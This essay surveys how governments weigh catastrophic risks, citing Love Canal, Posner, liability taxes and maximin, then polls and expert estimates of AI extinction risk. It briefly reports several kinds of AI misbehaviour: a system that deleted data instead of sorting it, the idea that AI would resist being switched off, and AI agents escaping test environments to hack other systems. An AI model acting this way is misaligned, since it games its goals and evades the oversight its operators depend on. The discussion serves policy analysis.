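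Precedents made pandemics much easier to plan for than AI catastrophe. The World Bank could base its $3 trillion estimate on the 1918 pandemic, and Munich Re could price its policies from a database of past outbreaks. Public health experts also broadly agreed on what to buy, such as laboratories, vaccines and trained staff. Nobody can give a comparable cost per person for protection against AI catastrophe, partly because researchers disagree about which measures would work. A government that spends little on AI safety may be neglecting the danger, or it may not know what to fund. Not knowing what to fund was a much weaker excuse for spending little on pandemic preparation before 2020.

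Smaller outbreaks also gave countries practice. South Korea's success in 2018 came three years after a serious outbreak of the same disease. Minor AI failures might also provide practice, but experience with influenza was of limited use even against another virus, a coronavirus.

Pandemic preparedness mostly requires governments to spend money. Preventing AI catastrophe might also require them to restrain profitable companies, which would resist. The comparison with pandemics may therefore make the political problem of AI look easier than it is.

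Insurance for AI catastrophe could face the same limits as insurance for pandemics. Richter and Wilson compare pandemics to malicious software, which can spread very quickly through connected computers around the world. A fault in an AI model used by thousands of firms could likewise cause losses everywhere at once. If nobody bought cover against such a fault, that alone would not prove that firms were ignoring the danger.

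A government could avoid repeating the mistake of 1976 when it faces a frightening but uncertain warning about AI. It could pay now to develop and test ways of shutting down dangerous AI systems and decide later whether to use them, just as Ford could have stored the vaccine. This works only if there is enough time between the warning and the harm. Officials in 1976 had eight months between the first cases and the first vaccinations, and nobody knows whether they would have even eight days to respond to a failing AI system.

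## Whether governments overreact or underreact to catastrophic risk

Governments have rushed to vaccinate people against a pandemic that never came, and they have left plans for a real one unfunded. Some scholars of law and economics argue that officials give in to public fear and spend heavily on small risks. Others argue that courts, regulators and elections give officials too little reason to prevent a disaster that has never happened. On both views, institutions matter as much as psychology because they can correct the public's mistakes or make them worse.

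### How a scare becomes a law

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argued that millions of people sometimes come to fear the same minor hazard at the same time because of an availability cascade, a chain reaction in which each person who voices a fear makes it seem more plausible to the next. Mental shortcuts can explain why one person misjudges a risk, but not why everyone makes the same error at once.

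Two processes drive the cascade, one informational and one reputational. To see the informational process, suppose three neighbours say that a waste dump causes cancer. A fourth, who knows nothing about it, assumes they can't all be wrong and agrees. A fifth then hears the claim from four people, although nobody has tested the soil. In the reputational process, people who doubt the danger keep quiet or pretend to agree because they don't want to seem callous or stupid. This strengthens the informational process, because someone who hears only alarm can't tell that some speakers are pretending. Activists, companies and officials can also start a cascade on purpose by publicising a striking case.

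Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in it, then covered the waste and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up there, with a school on the site. The canal overflowed in 1976, and newspapers reported black sludge and children with burns. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in early 1978 that these levels were no threat.

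Fear then spread much as the theory predicts. Lois Gibbs, a resident alarmed by the newspaper stories, went door to door with a petition, and people who missed the meetings heard about them from neighbours. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and wanted pregnant women and children under two to move out temporarily. Other residents asked why the dump would be safe for them if it was dangerous for a toddler. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. Some scientists soon said the danger was exaggerated, but people who said so risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

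In 1980 a panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had almost no effect. Somebody had leaked a study that found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents before other scientists could review it, and in May the New York Times put it on the front page. Residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. The same year, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste dumps. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

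Kuran and Sunstein thought the money could have saved far more lives elsewhere. Later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents, while smoking killed about 400,000 Americans a year.

Kuran and Sunstein's reading of the case is open to challenge. They relied partly on a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples, which found no contamination, and on the federal health department's conclusion that the area was as habitable as others nearby. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined that work in 1983 and concluded that the evidence could not show whether the area was safe. Waste dumps in general may also do more harm than Kuran and Sunstein believed. Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011), in *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, found that living close to a site before its clean-up was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of birth defects.

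Critics have also disputed their second case, Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer from it. A television report spread the claim and apple sales collapsed. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. But growers who sued over the broadcast lost because they could not prove it false, and in 1998 David Rall and Philip Landrigan argued in the Washington Post that the alarm had rested on solid science. Alar is also an odd example of government overreaction, because the EPA's estimate was far lower than the activists' and the manufacturer withdrew the product itself.

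Kuran and Sunstein allowed that readers might disagree about particular cases and said their general argument did not depend on any of them. This is a fair defence of the mechanism, which plausibly exists, but two or three disputed cases can't show how often it misleads governments.

They wanted to protect officials from sudden public pressure. Under their proposals, a committee in Congress would compare and rank risks, outside scientists would review the evidence behind new rules, and a public website would give the best current estimate of each danger. The White House office that reviews regulations would have more power to set priorities, and judges would strike down rules likely to do more harm than good. They cited an estimate that the government could save another 60,000 lives a year without spending more money. Protected officials could also act on serious risks that the public was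 ignoring.

These remedies suit hazards that scientists can measure. Alar's manufacturer could test the chemical on rats and mice, but a committee ranking AI catastrophe against air pollution would have no comparable test. It would have to rely on expert judgment. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledged that experts have their own biases and can be more overconfident than the public when events are hard to predict.

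It is also unclear which way a cascade would push opinion about AI. Ng saw people rewarded for sounding alarmed, while Critch knew academics who were afraid to. Kuran and Sunstein suggested detecting such pressure by running some surveys that promise anonymity and others that deliberately don't. If AI researchers gave higher probabilities of catastrophe under their own names than anonymously, social pressure would be inflating the alarm they expressed, and if they gave lower ones, it would be hiding some of their alarm.

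### Disasters too large for anyone to pay for

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the federal judge Richard Posner argued that governments do far too little about threats to human survival. He was an unlikely advocate of more regulation because he was a founder of the law-and-economics movement, which has often warned against government attempts to solve problems that markets could handle. According to Wiener's 2005 review, Posner defined these threats so strictly that even a pandemic that killed 20 to 40 million people did not qualify. He concentrated on four dangers: a large asteroid, abrupt climate change, a bioterrorist attack with an engineered germ, and a particle accelerator accident that would crush the Earth into a small lump.

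Posner thought that people are psychologically and politically disinclined to take such unlikely events seriously, and he used cost-benefit analysis to get around this. He valued each life at only $50,000, when American regulators used about $7 million, on the theory that people would pay next to nothing to avoid a very unlikely death. He then counted the six billion people alive at the time and, arbitrarily, six billion of their descendants:

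12 billion lives × $50,000 = $600 trillion

An accident with a one in 10 million chance of happening each year would then have an expected cost of $60 million a year. Using the regulators' value and counting only the living, extinction would cost $42 quadrillion, and the same accident would have an expected cost of $4.2 billion a year. Posner chose the low figure to show that precautions could be worthwhile even on conservative assumptions. These precautions included much better asteroid detection, a review of new scientific projects for catastrophic risk, taxes on greenhouse gases, and tighter security against bioterrorists that would curtail some civil liberties.

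Wiener welcomed the book, partly because a conservative had written it, but found many of the numbers crude. For example, economic theory does not support valuing lives less when the risk is smaller. Posner called his estimate of the benefits of accelerator experiments a "wild guess", and he gave no figure for losses from abrupt climate change because he could not assign it a probability. The result, like the figures Leigh cited, depends heavily on the probability used.

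A government that accepts Posner's arithmetic might still leave prevention to the companies that create the danger, expecting the threat of lawsuits to keep them careful. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, explained why this works badly for extreme losses. Catastrophes have fat tails, meaning that events far worse than anything on record are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. The Exxon Valdez spilled about 257,000 barrels of oil in 1989, and the BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 was nearly twenty times as large. Insurers set their prices from past losses, which in this case gave little indication that a spill could be so large.

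The law also limited what a company could lose. Liability for an oil spill was capped at $75 million unless the company had been grossly negligent or reckless. BP set up a $20 billion fund after its spill. Nuclear reactor operators had to buy only $375 million of private insurance. Even without a legal cap, damage beyond what a company can pay gives it no further financial reason to be careful.

Regulators are supposed to fill the gap, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubted that they could. Companies know much more about their own operations than regulators do, pay engineers much better than governments do, and can put political pressure on the agencies that inspect them. The two economists therefore proposed keeping inspections but relying mainly on financial incentives. The company in charge of a dangerous activity would face uncapped liability for the damage it caused and would have to show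 that it could pay for most accidents. It would also pay a tax equal to the expected damage beyond what it could pay.

Suppose a company has $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. The tax would be the $800 million difference. Officials may not know the odds, so they could invite insurers or rival firms to bid to cover a small share of the damage beyond the company's $20 billion. If the lowest bid to cover 5% of that excess was $40 million, the tax would be twenty times that, or $800 million.

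This could make AI companies more careful about accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars. It would work less well when one company trains a model and thousands of others adapt it, because it is best suited to activities that a single firm controls. It would fail for extinction, because bidders would know that nobody would be left to collect, so the lowest bid for a share of that risk would be close to zero. Officials would have to set the tax themselves, and they don't know the probability of extinction either.

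Leigh complained that politicians have nothing to show for preventing a disaster. Viscusi and Zeckhauser pointed out that even if antiterrorism measures halved the chance of another attack like September 11, nobody could tell. Voters seem to give politicians little credit for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although they estimated that each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 of later damage.

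Preparations for storms and floods are easier for voters to judge because these disasters return often enough to show whether the preparations worked. Voters would not have that chance with an AI catastrophe. Still, the public demanded Superfund, which was a prevention programme. The two findings are compatible if voters want prevention only while they are frightened of a danger, which would fit the history of pandemics.

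### Counting precautions

Love Canal and the BP spill are hand-picked examples, and anyone can counter one example with another. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004.

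They found no significant difference between European and American strictness when averaged over the 100 risks. There was some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European strictness after about 1990, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book that Wiener edited with Hammitt and others, added detailed case studies and also described each side as strict about some dangers and relaxed about others. The American response to terrorism and climate change, which had looked puzzling, was therefore fairly typical.

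This is good evidence against the idea that one political culture is cautious and the other reckless. It can't show whether either government does too much or too little, because the researchers compared the two only with each other, not with a correct level of precaution. Both could have overreacted to all 100 risks. A random sample from such a list will also include very few risks that could kill millions of people, and each of those counts the same as a minor one.

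The finding means that general tendencies are not a safe basis for predicting how a government will treat AI. If precaution is selective, a state that panics about one technology may neglect the next, and its response may depend on recent accidents, lobbying, or who is in office.

### Choosing without odds

Posner could not put a probability on abrupt climate change, and many people would say they cannot put one on AI catastrophe either. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that such cases differ from ordinary risk. Under what scholars now call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but, unlike a gambler at a roulette table, cannot assign them probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asked whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and thought nobody had a basis for an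 answer.

A government can sometimes decide whether to regulate without knowing the odds. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits will fall between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. When the outcome could be wonderful or ruinous, it needs another guide. One candidate is the maximin rule, which says to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. This rule leads to what Sunstein calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators would take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks even without knowing how likely they are.

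This is the minimax rule that some students followed in the experiments on probability neglect. Those students ignored odds they had been given, which a regulator who doesn't know the odds cannot do.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued for the rule with a simple example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the chance of the bullet is one in ten million, A may be the better choice. If nobody knows the chance, most people would take B. Gardiner borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls three conditions under which the rule makes sense: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He added that the threat must be realistic, so that the rule doesn't apply to every disaster someone can imagine.

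Sunstein considered four objections, starting with the weakest:

1. The rule is trivial. Everyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, but real precautions cost a great deal. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so Rawls's second condition fails.
2. The rule requires infinite fear of risk. Nobody would give up a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life to avoid a 0.0001% chance of a terrible one. Sunstein rejected this objection because it supplies the very probabilities that are missing.
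3. Uncertainty does not exist. Economists such as Milton Friedman held that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replied that one could infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors as well, and that this would not make them well founded.
4. Uncertainty of the pure kind is rare. Regulators can usually say something, for example that the chance of catastrophe is above 1% and below 5%. Sunstein largely accepted this, but added that exotic cases do arise and that "we are living with some of them".

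As a compromise, he proposed that before following maximin, a regulator should ask how much worse an option's worst case is than those of the alternatives, and what would be lost by rejecting that option. Suppose that a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, with unknown odds. Maximin would require banning it, which would be foolish because the loss is bearable and the possible gain is huge. A society that applied maximin to every potential catastrophe could also spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening.

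Yet Sunstein thought strong protective measures were reasonable when the possible harm is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he named AI as one example. Twenty-five years earlier, he and Kuran had warned about costly measures against tiny risks. These views are consistent, since scientists could estimate the risk from Alar but can't estimate the risk of extinction. People who think the danger of AI catastrophe is exaggerated, however, would say it is comparable to the risk from Alar.

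Maximin might also give no answer about AI. A world that gives up advanced AI could still suffer an engineered pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. If the worst case is extinction whichever option a government chooses, maximin can't rank the options. The government then has to judge which option makes extinction more likely, which requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without.

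### The rules applied to AI

The law professor Matthew Tokson had fewer reservations. His Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) responds to an argument in *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter by computer scientists critical of claims about AI, that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI. Tokson replied that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise odds, and that maximin justifies regulating AI now. He spoke favorably of a California bill that would have required the most advanced developers to take basic safety measures, calling it a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed it later that month.

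Tokson also denied that the odds are wholly unknown. One can divide the route to extinction into steps that have precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, like one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted the data instead. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of becoming far more capable than people, a 40% chance of then having the wrong goals, and a 50% chance of then causing extinction gets 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Someone who prefers 20%, 10% and 5% gets 0.1%. The precedents show that none of the steps is absurd, but they don't favour one set of numbers over the other.

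Tokson's two arguments also conflict. Maximin is a rule for decisions where the probabilities are unknown. If the experts' estimates are good enough to use, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough, and a 10% chance of extinction would justify enormous spending without any special rule. Tokson cited a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In a large survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published the same year, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question.

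In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt focused more on how to regulate AI than on whether to. The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an extreme event that is hard to predict but looks obvious afterwards. Like Leigh, Kolt blamed companies' incentives for their neglect of such events, and he criticised American and European proposals of the time for concentrating on immediate problems. Only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. Some of the harms Kolt had in mind, such as political polarisation, fall well short of AI catastrophe.

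Regulators of a new technology face a dilemma that David Collingridge described. Early on, they can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. Later they know, but by then society depends on it and change is expensive. Kolt wanted regulation that adapts. Officials would protect whistleblowers, test the newest systems or require companies to disclose what they find, and revise the rules as they learn. They would also run experiments. For example, a government could offer randomly chosen groups different rewards for finding flaws in high-risk AI systems, then plant flaws to see whether anyone found them.

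He also recommended using several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three will fail together 0.1% of the time. If they share a weakness, perhaps because all three rely on what the company reports about its own system, they could fail together as much as 10% of the time.

Adaptive rules could clash with the safeguards against panic that Kuran and Sunstein proposed, because a rule that officials can revise every few months is also easier for a frightened public or a determined lobby to change. And officials cannot learn from a disaster that nobody survives, as Wiener noted. Kolt thought governments must anticipate the worst cases, and he wanted those cases to get extra weight in cost-benefit analysis. But he opposed pursuing safety regardless of the drawbacks, since heavy restrictions could also slow research that makes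 AI safer. He did not say how much extra weight the worst cases should get, which could determine whether a given restriction is judged worthwhile.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate some of the missing numbers. It argues that analysts can't list the things that might go wrong with advanced AI, let alone say how likely they are. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, including their causes and what might have limited the damage. Separate teams of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and everyone would then repeat the process.

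The underlying model comes from insurance. Total losses over a period are the sum of the losses from each event,

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the cost of one. In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average cost. A type of disaster expected once in fifty years, at an average cost of $100 billion, would have an expected cost of $2 billion a year.

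Carpenter and colleagues hope to temper both complacency and overreaction by having writers imagine disasters and underwriters price them. Imagining a new disaster adds it to the risks being considered, and pricing it may show that a frightening story is very unlikely. It makes sense to keep the two groups apart, because a detailed story can make a danger seem more probable. Underwriters have more practice with odds than most people, but they would be reading the same vivid stories and could still be swayed by them.

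The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind and the 100 pounds of TNT. Insurers had to estimate only the cost of the explosion, not its likelihood, and underwriters can do that from the value of the buildings and the number of workers nearby. For AI catastrophe they would also have to estimate the likelihood, with no claims history to consult.

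## What the public and experts think about AI catastrophe, and what is done about it

In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, but only 6% listed AI among their two top political issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all those surveyed thought extinction likely but did not list AI, and about 2% thought it likely and listed AI.

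So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Both figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction evidently made little difference to people's priorities. Most voters who listed AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

### How likely the public thinks it is

In Politico's September poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune noted that the poll followed warnings from people in the AI industry. The share was more than double the 27% in June, but the June question used the word "likely", which suggests a chance above one half, while someone could call a 5% risk moderate. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, 5% was the median American's estimate for extinction from any cause. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified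 of AI*, treated the Politico poll as evidence of terror, although a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

Estimates far above 5% come from people who chose to hear about the danger. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and the event's moderator wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which analyses survey answers from the 89 people who responded both before and after the talk.

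The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates the change. People picked one of seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

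This audience is a poor guide to public opinion, because people who already worry about AI are the most likely to attend a talk about human extinction. Before the talk began, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When YouGov put the same statement to 1,001 American voters in 2023, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. The passage of time may explain some of the difference, but probably not a gap of 50 points.

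The Harvard question also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who answered 50% but thought there was only a 40% chance that governments would leave the companies alone might put the overall risk not far above 20%.

### What experts and forecasters think

The Harvard organisers adapted their question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The 1,321 researchers who answered the original question gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The average was higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

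Experts' answers also depend on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked another group how likely it was that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or something similar, the median answer was 10%. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Naming a mechanism apparently made the danger seem more plausible, as Hertwig and Wulff would predict.

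Professional forecasters have given much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions about world events. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
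| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Both groups had thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which one did. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. On the questions settled by 2025, the institute found no link between how accurate people had been and how much long-term risk they saw, so we can't use their accuracy so far to judge whose estimate of extinction risk is better.

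All these estimates date from 2022 and 2023, when AI was much less capable, and the same people might give very different answers today. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports a more recent estimate from one person, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%.

Experts may disagree partly because they have read different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. Most knew machine learning well, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned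 about catastrophe.

Field found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system. The other expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought those risks were generally overstated.

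Those who think the danger is neglected can argue that sceptics have not studied it, but concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded. A sceptic could just as easily point out that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

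### How worried people are

Small changes in the wording of a question about worry can produce very different results. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 73% were. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 American adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 the figure was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Even the liberal figure was well below Quinnipiac's 73%, probably because people worry more readily that AI could threaten human survival than that it will end the human race.

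Questions about concern also mix probability and severity. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that YouGov's wording is ambiguous, so some people may answer based on how likely they think extinction is, and others based on how bad it would be. Nearly everyone would be very concerned about extinction if they assumed it was going to happen.

Some people who worry about AI and survival are thinking of human misuse rather than machines that escape control. Asked to choose in a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

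Present harms worry people more than extinction does. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about biased decisions and job losses.

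The headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms. This counts against Richards and colleagues' prediction that talk of extinction would distract people from those harms, and against Weber's idea of a finite pool of worry. But the experiments measured what people worried about after reading headlines, and a legislature with time for only one AI bill might still have to choose between addressing catastrophe and addressing present harms.

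The results also fit poorly with the theory that dread makes people ignore probability. Biased decisions are far less terrible than extinction but much more likely, so people who considered probability might well worry about them more.

Americans also see less danger from AI to themselves than to society. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% thought AI would be highly risky for society, while 24.1% thought it would be for them personally. Human extinction would kill the respondents too, so most were probably thinking of other risks. The survey had introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations. Optimism bias could also explain part of the gap.

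General unease about AI has grown while more people have been using it. In a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in everyday life, up from 37% in 2021. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who feared technology would make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. Neither question was about catastrophe, so the results should not count as evidence that the public fears one.

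### Whether the events of autumn 2026 changed minds

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December. If people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), incidents like these should have made AI catastrophe seem more likely.

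Some polls suggest that the public is becoming more worried about AI. An Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September found concern rising quickly in the United States, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also rose in Britain after a week of warnings.

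Other measures barely moved. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast in a late September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The Pew and AP-NORC results are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure and almost none of AP-NORC's were. None of the three questions was about catastrophe.

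The availability heuristic also can't explain why liberals and conservatives reacted so differently. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one among conservatives, although both groups could read about the same incidents. Who gives the warning may matter more. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that citing warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

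An identifiable victim may attract more attention than any warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. This is what the availability heuristic predicts, but the harm in this case had actually happened. The AI agents that escaped in 2026 had not harmed anyone the public could name.

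A better test would repeat the June question about whether extinction is likely, using the same wording and a similar sample. Jain and colleagues expect that opinion could change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. They compare it with abortion, where polls did not show how much overturning Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

### Where it ranks

In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and make the economy grow, though respondents did not have to choose between these aims.

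AI ranks much lower when people weigh it against other issues. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, voters' top concerns were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). No more than 1% of respondents named computers or technology in any of seven readings of Gallup's open question up to July 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

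| What people had to do | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the importance of keeping AI under human control | AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Say how concerned they were about a threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Choose their two top issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% chose AI |
| Name the country's most important problem without a list | Gallup, July 2026 | At most 1% named technology |

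A low score in the Gallup poll doesn't show that Americans are unconcerned, since terrorism never got above 1% in those seven readings either, even though Americans care about it. People mostly answer an open question with whatever is bothering them at the moment, so a disaster that has not happened will nearly always score low. The June survey is better evidence of low priority, because it was about AI and let respondents name two issues.

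The pattern extends beyond the United States. In June 2025 researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which cites this survey, argues that this low priority matters even when the public supports regulation, because lobbyists and officials have more influence over issues that voters are not paying attention to.

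Support for regulation is also a poor measure of fear. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But Engagious found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Someone may want safety standards because of fraud, job losses or distrust of the companies, and 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

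### Money, promises and laws

AI companies rarely publish how much they spend on safety, so it can only be compared roughly with spending on development. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded government bodies that test AI for dangerous abilities, has had a budget of about £66 million a year. Even if the world spent $1 billion a year on preventing AI catastrophe, that would be 0.25% of those four companies' capital spending in 2025.

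The lower of the figures that Leigh took from the economist Charles Jones, 1% of GDP, would be about $300 billion a year for the United States alone, and current safety spending is tiny by comparison. But a large gap between safety spending and other AI spending doesn't prove neglect, because safety research needs far fewer chips than running chatbots for a billion people. Some development work, such as training models to follow instructions, may also make them safer.

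AI companies do not always give safety research the resources they promise. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. A year later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that.

Governments did considerably more about AI risk in 2025 and 2026 than before. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026, it has been able to restrict the sale of general-purpose AI models and fine their makers up to 3% of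 global annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, 3% is $1.5 billion.

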